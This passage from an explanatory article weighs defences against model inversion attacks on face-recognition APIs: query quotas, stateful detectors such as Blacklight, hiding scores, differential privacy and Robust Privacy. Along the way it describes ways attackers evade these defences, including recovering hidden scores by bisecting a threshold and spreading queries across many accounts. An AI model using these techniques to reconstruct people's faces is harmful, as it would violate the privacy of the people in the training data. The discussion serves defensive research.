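| 2.7 million | Label-only adversarial example from 2018 | $2,700 | 31 days |
| 12.66 million | LOKT, surrogates covering 1,000 people | $12,660 | 147 days |

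The strongest evidence for this premise is the 2.7 million queries, but they come from an early attack with a different goal. A more relevant comparison is the cost of recovering one face, which is $3.50 with SMILE and $15 with BREP-MI, or about $60 if BREP-MI runs until its stopping rule ends the search. By that comparison, hiding scores would make the attack 4 to 17 times as expensive, though the ratio is rough because the two attacks targeted different models. Even $60 would hardly deter someone with a strong reason to want a particular person's face.

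Raising the price would also hurt honest customers. A quota can be more effective because it also limits attackers who don't care about the money. At 1,000 queries a day, SMILE would need four days, BREP-MI 15 to 60 days, and LOKT almost 35 years. Label-only attacks generally need more queries, so a quota works better if the API also hides scores.

An attacker can get around a quota by opening many accounts. With 100 accounts, LOKT would take about four months instead of 35 years. Low quotas are also impractical for a service whose ordinary customers send millions of photographs. They suit a system such as a door lock, where each person needs to submit only a few images a day.

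### Can the operator notice the attack?

A search usually sends many images that differ only slightly, while ordinary customers mostly send unrelated ones. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) turned this difference into a detector. "Stateful" means that the detector remembers earlier queries. For each new image, it

1. uses a neural network to convert the image into a short list of numbers, so that images that look alike get similar lists;
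2. finds the k most similar images among that user's recent queries;
3. averages their distances from the new image;
4. flags the query if the average is below a threshold.

The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the model's training images if they arrived in random order. At that rate, a million queries a day would cause about 1,000 false alarms. Real traffic could easily produce more, because people often submit several photographs of the same thing.

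A detector that checks each account separately also misses an attacker who spreads queries over several accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by comparing each query with recent queries from all accounts. The system fingerprints each image by applying one-way hashes (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) to samples of its content. Nearly identical images share most of their hashes, so the system can quickly find close matches among millions of earlier queries.

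Blacklight detected most of the adversarial-example attacks in its tests within two to six queries. Detecting the Boundary Attack took more queries, but fewer than 40 on average. For every attack except the Boundary Attack, Blacklight flagged more than 90% of the queries, compared with less than 2% for the 2019 detector. The share of queries flagged matters if the attacker continues after the first alarm. When the operator rejected every flagged query, the attacks' success rate fell to zero with Blacklight but stayed between 78% and 100% with the older detector.

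It is hard to tell an attacker from a customer who sends many similar images. A security camera, for example, may send thousands of nearly identical frames. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises detectors that compare queries only in pairs, because a single close match can be innocent.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, added a second check. Their detector first groups similar queries, then examines how the model's scores change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, which leaves a pattern in the scores over time. Lee and colleagues expect ordinary camera frames to lack this pattern. The operator can run this check even if the API returns only labels, because the model still computes the scores.

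The new detector found all the attack sequences, compared with 97% for earlier detectors, and cut the false-alarm rate from 42% to 6%. A 6% rate is still high when attacks are rare. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is an attacker and the same rates apply to customers. For every 1,000 customers, the detector would flag the attacker and about 60 innocent customers, so 98% of the flagged customers would be innocent. An operator could slow down or review these accounts, but could hardly ban them all.

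These results also come from adversarial examples, where the attacker has to stay close to an original photograph. Blacklight relies on that constraint, which inversion attacks don't have. Towards the end of an inversion search for one person, the attacker does send many similar faces, and Li and colleagues expect a provider to notice them. But faces generated from neighbouring latent vectors can differ in many pixels at once, so a detector designed for tiny changes might miss them.

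Attacks that train a surrogate are probably even harder to detect by similarity, because most of their queries show different faces. An operator would have to look instead for an unusual number of queries or mix of images. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) concludes that monitoring query patterns works well against large numbers of structured queries but may fail against attackers who adapt to it. Adaptive attacks have also made several similarity detectors less effective. Zhou and colleagues consider it an open question whether an operator can flag inversion queries without harming legitimate users.

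### Do legitimate users need the scores?

Some users don't need confidence scores. A photo app can file a picture under "beach" without showing a number, as Google Photos did in 2018, according to Ilyas and colleagues. Other users rely on scores to decide when to trust the model. A hospital might send uncertain scans to a specialist first, and a company might unlock a door only when a face match scores above a certain threshold. Customers also need scores to check whether the model is calibrated on their own data.

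For example, suppose a calibrated model labels 1,000 photographs, giving 800 of them a score of 0.99 and the other 200 a score of 0.6. It should make about 8 mistakes in the first group and 80 in the second. A customer who sees the scores can check the 200 doubtful photographs by hand and end up with about 8 mistakes. Without scores, the customer has to choose which 200 to check at random, and about 70 mistakes remain.

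The operator can avoid much of this loss by applying the threshold itself and returning "unsure" for low scores. The customer then learns which 200 photographs to check without seeing their scores. But if callers can set the threshold freely, an attacker can send the same image with different thresholds and find its score by bisection. Ten queries are enough to determine the score to within 0.001.

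Large providers mostly publish scores. According to the documentation described at the start, AWS and Google Cloud return confidences with the labels, and AWS lets the caller set the minimum confidence. An operator that wants to hide scores on such a platform may therefore need to put its own service in front of the provider's API.

A provider might also try to prevent attacks by publishing only some scores. Google Cloud Vision, a general image-labelling service, published only some in 2018, although not necessarily as a defence. Its confidence scores were apparently neither probabilities nor logits, and Google published no full list of the classes. Ilyas and colleagues attacked it by starting with a photograph of a dog and gradually making it look like a photograph of skiers, while keeping "dog" among the returned labels. People would see skiers in the final image, but the service gave "dog"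 a confidence of 91%.

This was an adversarial example, and the attackers started with a photograph of the target class, so it doesn't show that anyone could have recovered private images from the service. It does show that a search can succeed on a commercial system even when the scores are incomplete and hard to interpret, because the attackers only needed the score for "dog" to rise as the image became more dog-like to the model.

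### Differential privacy

An operator can also change the model so that its answers, with or without scores, are less useful to an attacker. Differential privacy is the best-known way to limit what a model reveals about its training data. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

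In (ε, δ)-differential privacy, ε is the privacy budget and δ is a small allowance for failure. When ε is small, adding or removing one record barely changes which models training is likely to produce. The usual method for neural networks, DP-SGD, limits the size of each training example's gradient and adds random noise before updating the model.

This guarantee covers individual records, but typical instance reconstruction recovers what a class's records have in common. Suppose Dev has 20 photographs in the training data. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, removing one photograph can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. Removing all 20 can change it by up to e^20, or about 485 million, so the guarantee is almost useless for protecting Dev's face as a whole. Treating all of Dev's photographs as one record would fix this, but the model would need much more noise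 and might no longer recognise Dev.

Zhou and colleagues describe the same limitation and note that in experiments, differential privacy often fails to stop inversion unless it also makes the model much less useful. In an early example, the 2014 warfarin study simulated clinical trials and found that privacy budgets strict enough to prevent the attack led to doses that increased patients' risk of stroke, bleeding and death.

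### Training the model to depend less on its inputs

Several defences try to limit how much detail about the input passes through the model. MID penalises the mutual information between inputs and outputs, which measures how much one reveals about the other. BiDO trains the network's internal features to depend less on the input and more on the correct label. A third defence trains the network on public data, freezes its early layers, and then trains only the later layers on the private data.

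Li and colleagues tested these defences and negative label smoothing against attacks that use scores. The table gives results for a network trained on VGGFace2 that was 94.5% accurate without a defence.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | MIRROR | RLB-MI | SMILE | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDO | 2.3 points | 12.2% | 8.2% | 22.5% | 93.9% |
| MID | 3.2 points | 8.2% | 6.1% | 14.3% | 93.9% |
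| Negative label smoothing | 2.1 points | 8.2% | 4.1% | 30.6% | 87.8% |
| Frozen early layers | 0.7 points | 6.1% | 14.3% | 20.4% | 81.6% |

For comparison, SMILE reached 42% to 44% on two other VGGFace2 models without defences. Li and colleagues conclude that these defences hinder attackers who use an API much more than attackers who have the model. The defences therefore help an operator who can keep the model's parameters secret. The difference also suggests that they leave the information in the model and only make it harder to extract through queries.

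In label-only tests on CelebA models, BiDO and MID cut BREP-MI's attack accuracy from between 57% and 74% to just under 40%, but LOKT still reached about 60%, compared with 87% to 94% without a defence. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore still reconstruct most of the targeted faces, at least as judged by the evaluation classifier. The CelebA models covered far fewer people than the VGGFace2 models, so the two sets of tests don't show whether defences work better against attacks that use scores or attacks that use labels.

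Results can also depend heavily on details of the model. Zhou and colleagues cite a defence called LoFt that limits how many independent features the network can use. It cut a white-box attack's accuracy on FaceScrub from 82.2% to 13.0% while lowering the model's accuracy by only 1.1 points. But with 512-dimensional features, the attack's accuracy rose to 77.8%.

### Keeping the label constant around each input

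Robust Privacy, the defence by Jin and colleagues, leaves the trained network alone and changes how the API computes each label. The API makes N copies of the submitted image, adds normally distributed noise of size σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. As with the averaged labels described earlier, the shares change only gradually as the image moves, so a label with a large majority can't lose it at once. If the top label's share is at least p_A and no other label's share exceeds p_B, the answer stays the same within a distance of

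R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations, as before. The API estimates the shares from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The operator also has to keep the shares secret, because they would give the attacker a smooth confidence score.

Jin and colleagues ran BREP-MI on 100 of the 1,000 people a CelebA model recognised. They compared Robust Privacy, using 100 copies per query, with DP-SGD and randomised response, which sometimes replaces the label with a random one.

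| Defence | Model accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Randomised response | 95.4% | 71% |
| DP-SGD, little noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |

The 4% success rate mentioned earlier required even more noise (σ = 0.1), so it probably came with a larger loss of accuracy than any other Robust Privacy setting in the table. The settings around 0.05 look more practical, but they still multiply the computation required, since the model must classify 100 images per query.

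The accuracy figures may be too optimistic. The test used one photograph of each person, and the unprotected model identified all 1,000 correctly. Face recognisers in these experiments usually make some mistakes on new photographs, so the model may have been trained on these. Noise could reduce its accuracy more on new photographs.

The comparison with DP-SGD also doesn't quite test differential privacy, because the privacy budgets ranged from about 3 million to 115 million, far too high for a meaningful guarantee. DP-SGD required different normalisation layers, and this change may account for part of the drop in attack success.

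It is less clear why Robust Privacy works so well. It would do nothing in the toy classifier, because the boundary is flat and the noise is equally likely to push a copy either way, so the most common label would almost always be the original one. Any protection must therefore come from smoothing out bends and small irregularities in a real network's boundary.

The guaranteed distance is also tiny. With σ = 0.05, even if all 100 copies got the same label, the API could guarantee with 99% confidence that its answer would stay the same only within a distance of about 0.085. If a change of that size were spread evenly over the 12,288 numbers in a 64-by-64-pixel colour image, each number would change by about a sixty-fifth of the noise added to it. BREP-MI's probes in latent space probably change the image much more than this, so the guarantee doesn't explain why the attack failed. An attack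 adapted to the noisy vote might do better.

Robust Privacy gave modest protection against attribute inference. Jin and colleagues trained a model on insurance records to identify high-risk patients, then tried to infer a patient's age from a "high-risk" label and the rest of the record. Without protection, the label was typically compatible with an age range of 23.5 years. One setting widened this range to 27.7 years but reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 92.9%. A stronger setting widened it to 30.0 years and reduced accuracy to 84.2%.

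Surrogate attacks may get around the defence. When Jin and colleagues trained a copy of a protected image classifier from its labels, increasing the noise made both the copy and the original less accurate. They conclude that Robust Privacy hides small changes around each query but leaves the model's overall behaviour open to copying. LOKT depends on that overall behaviour, so it would be a more demanding test of the defence than BREP-MI. Jin and colleagues recommend limiting the number of queries to counter copying, which an operator can do alongside Robust Privacy.
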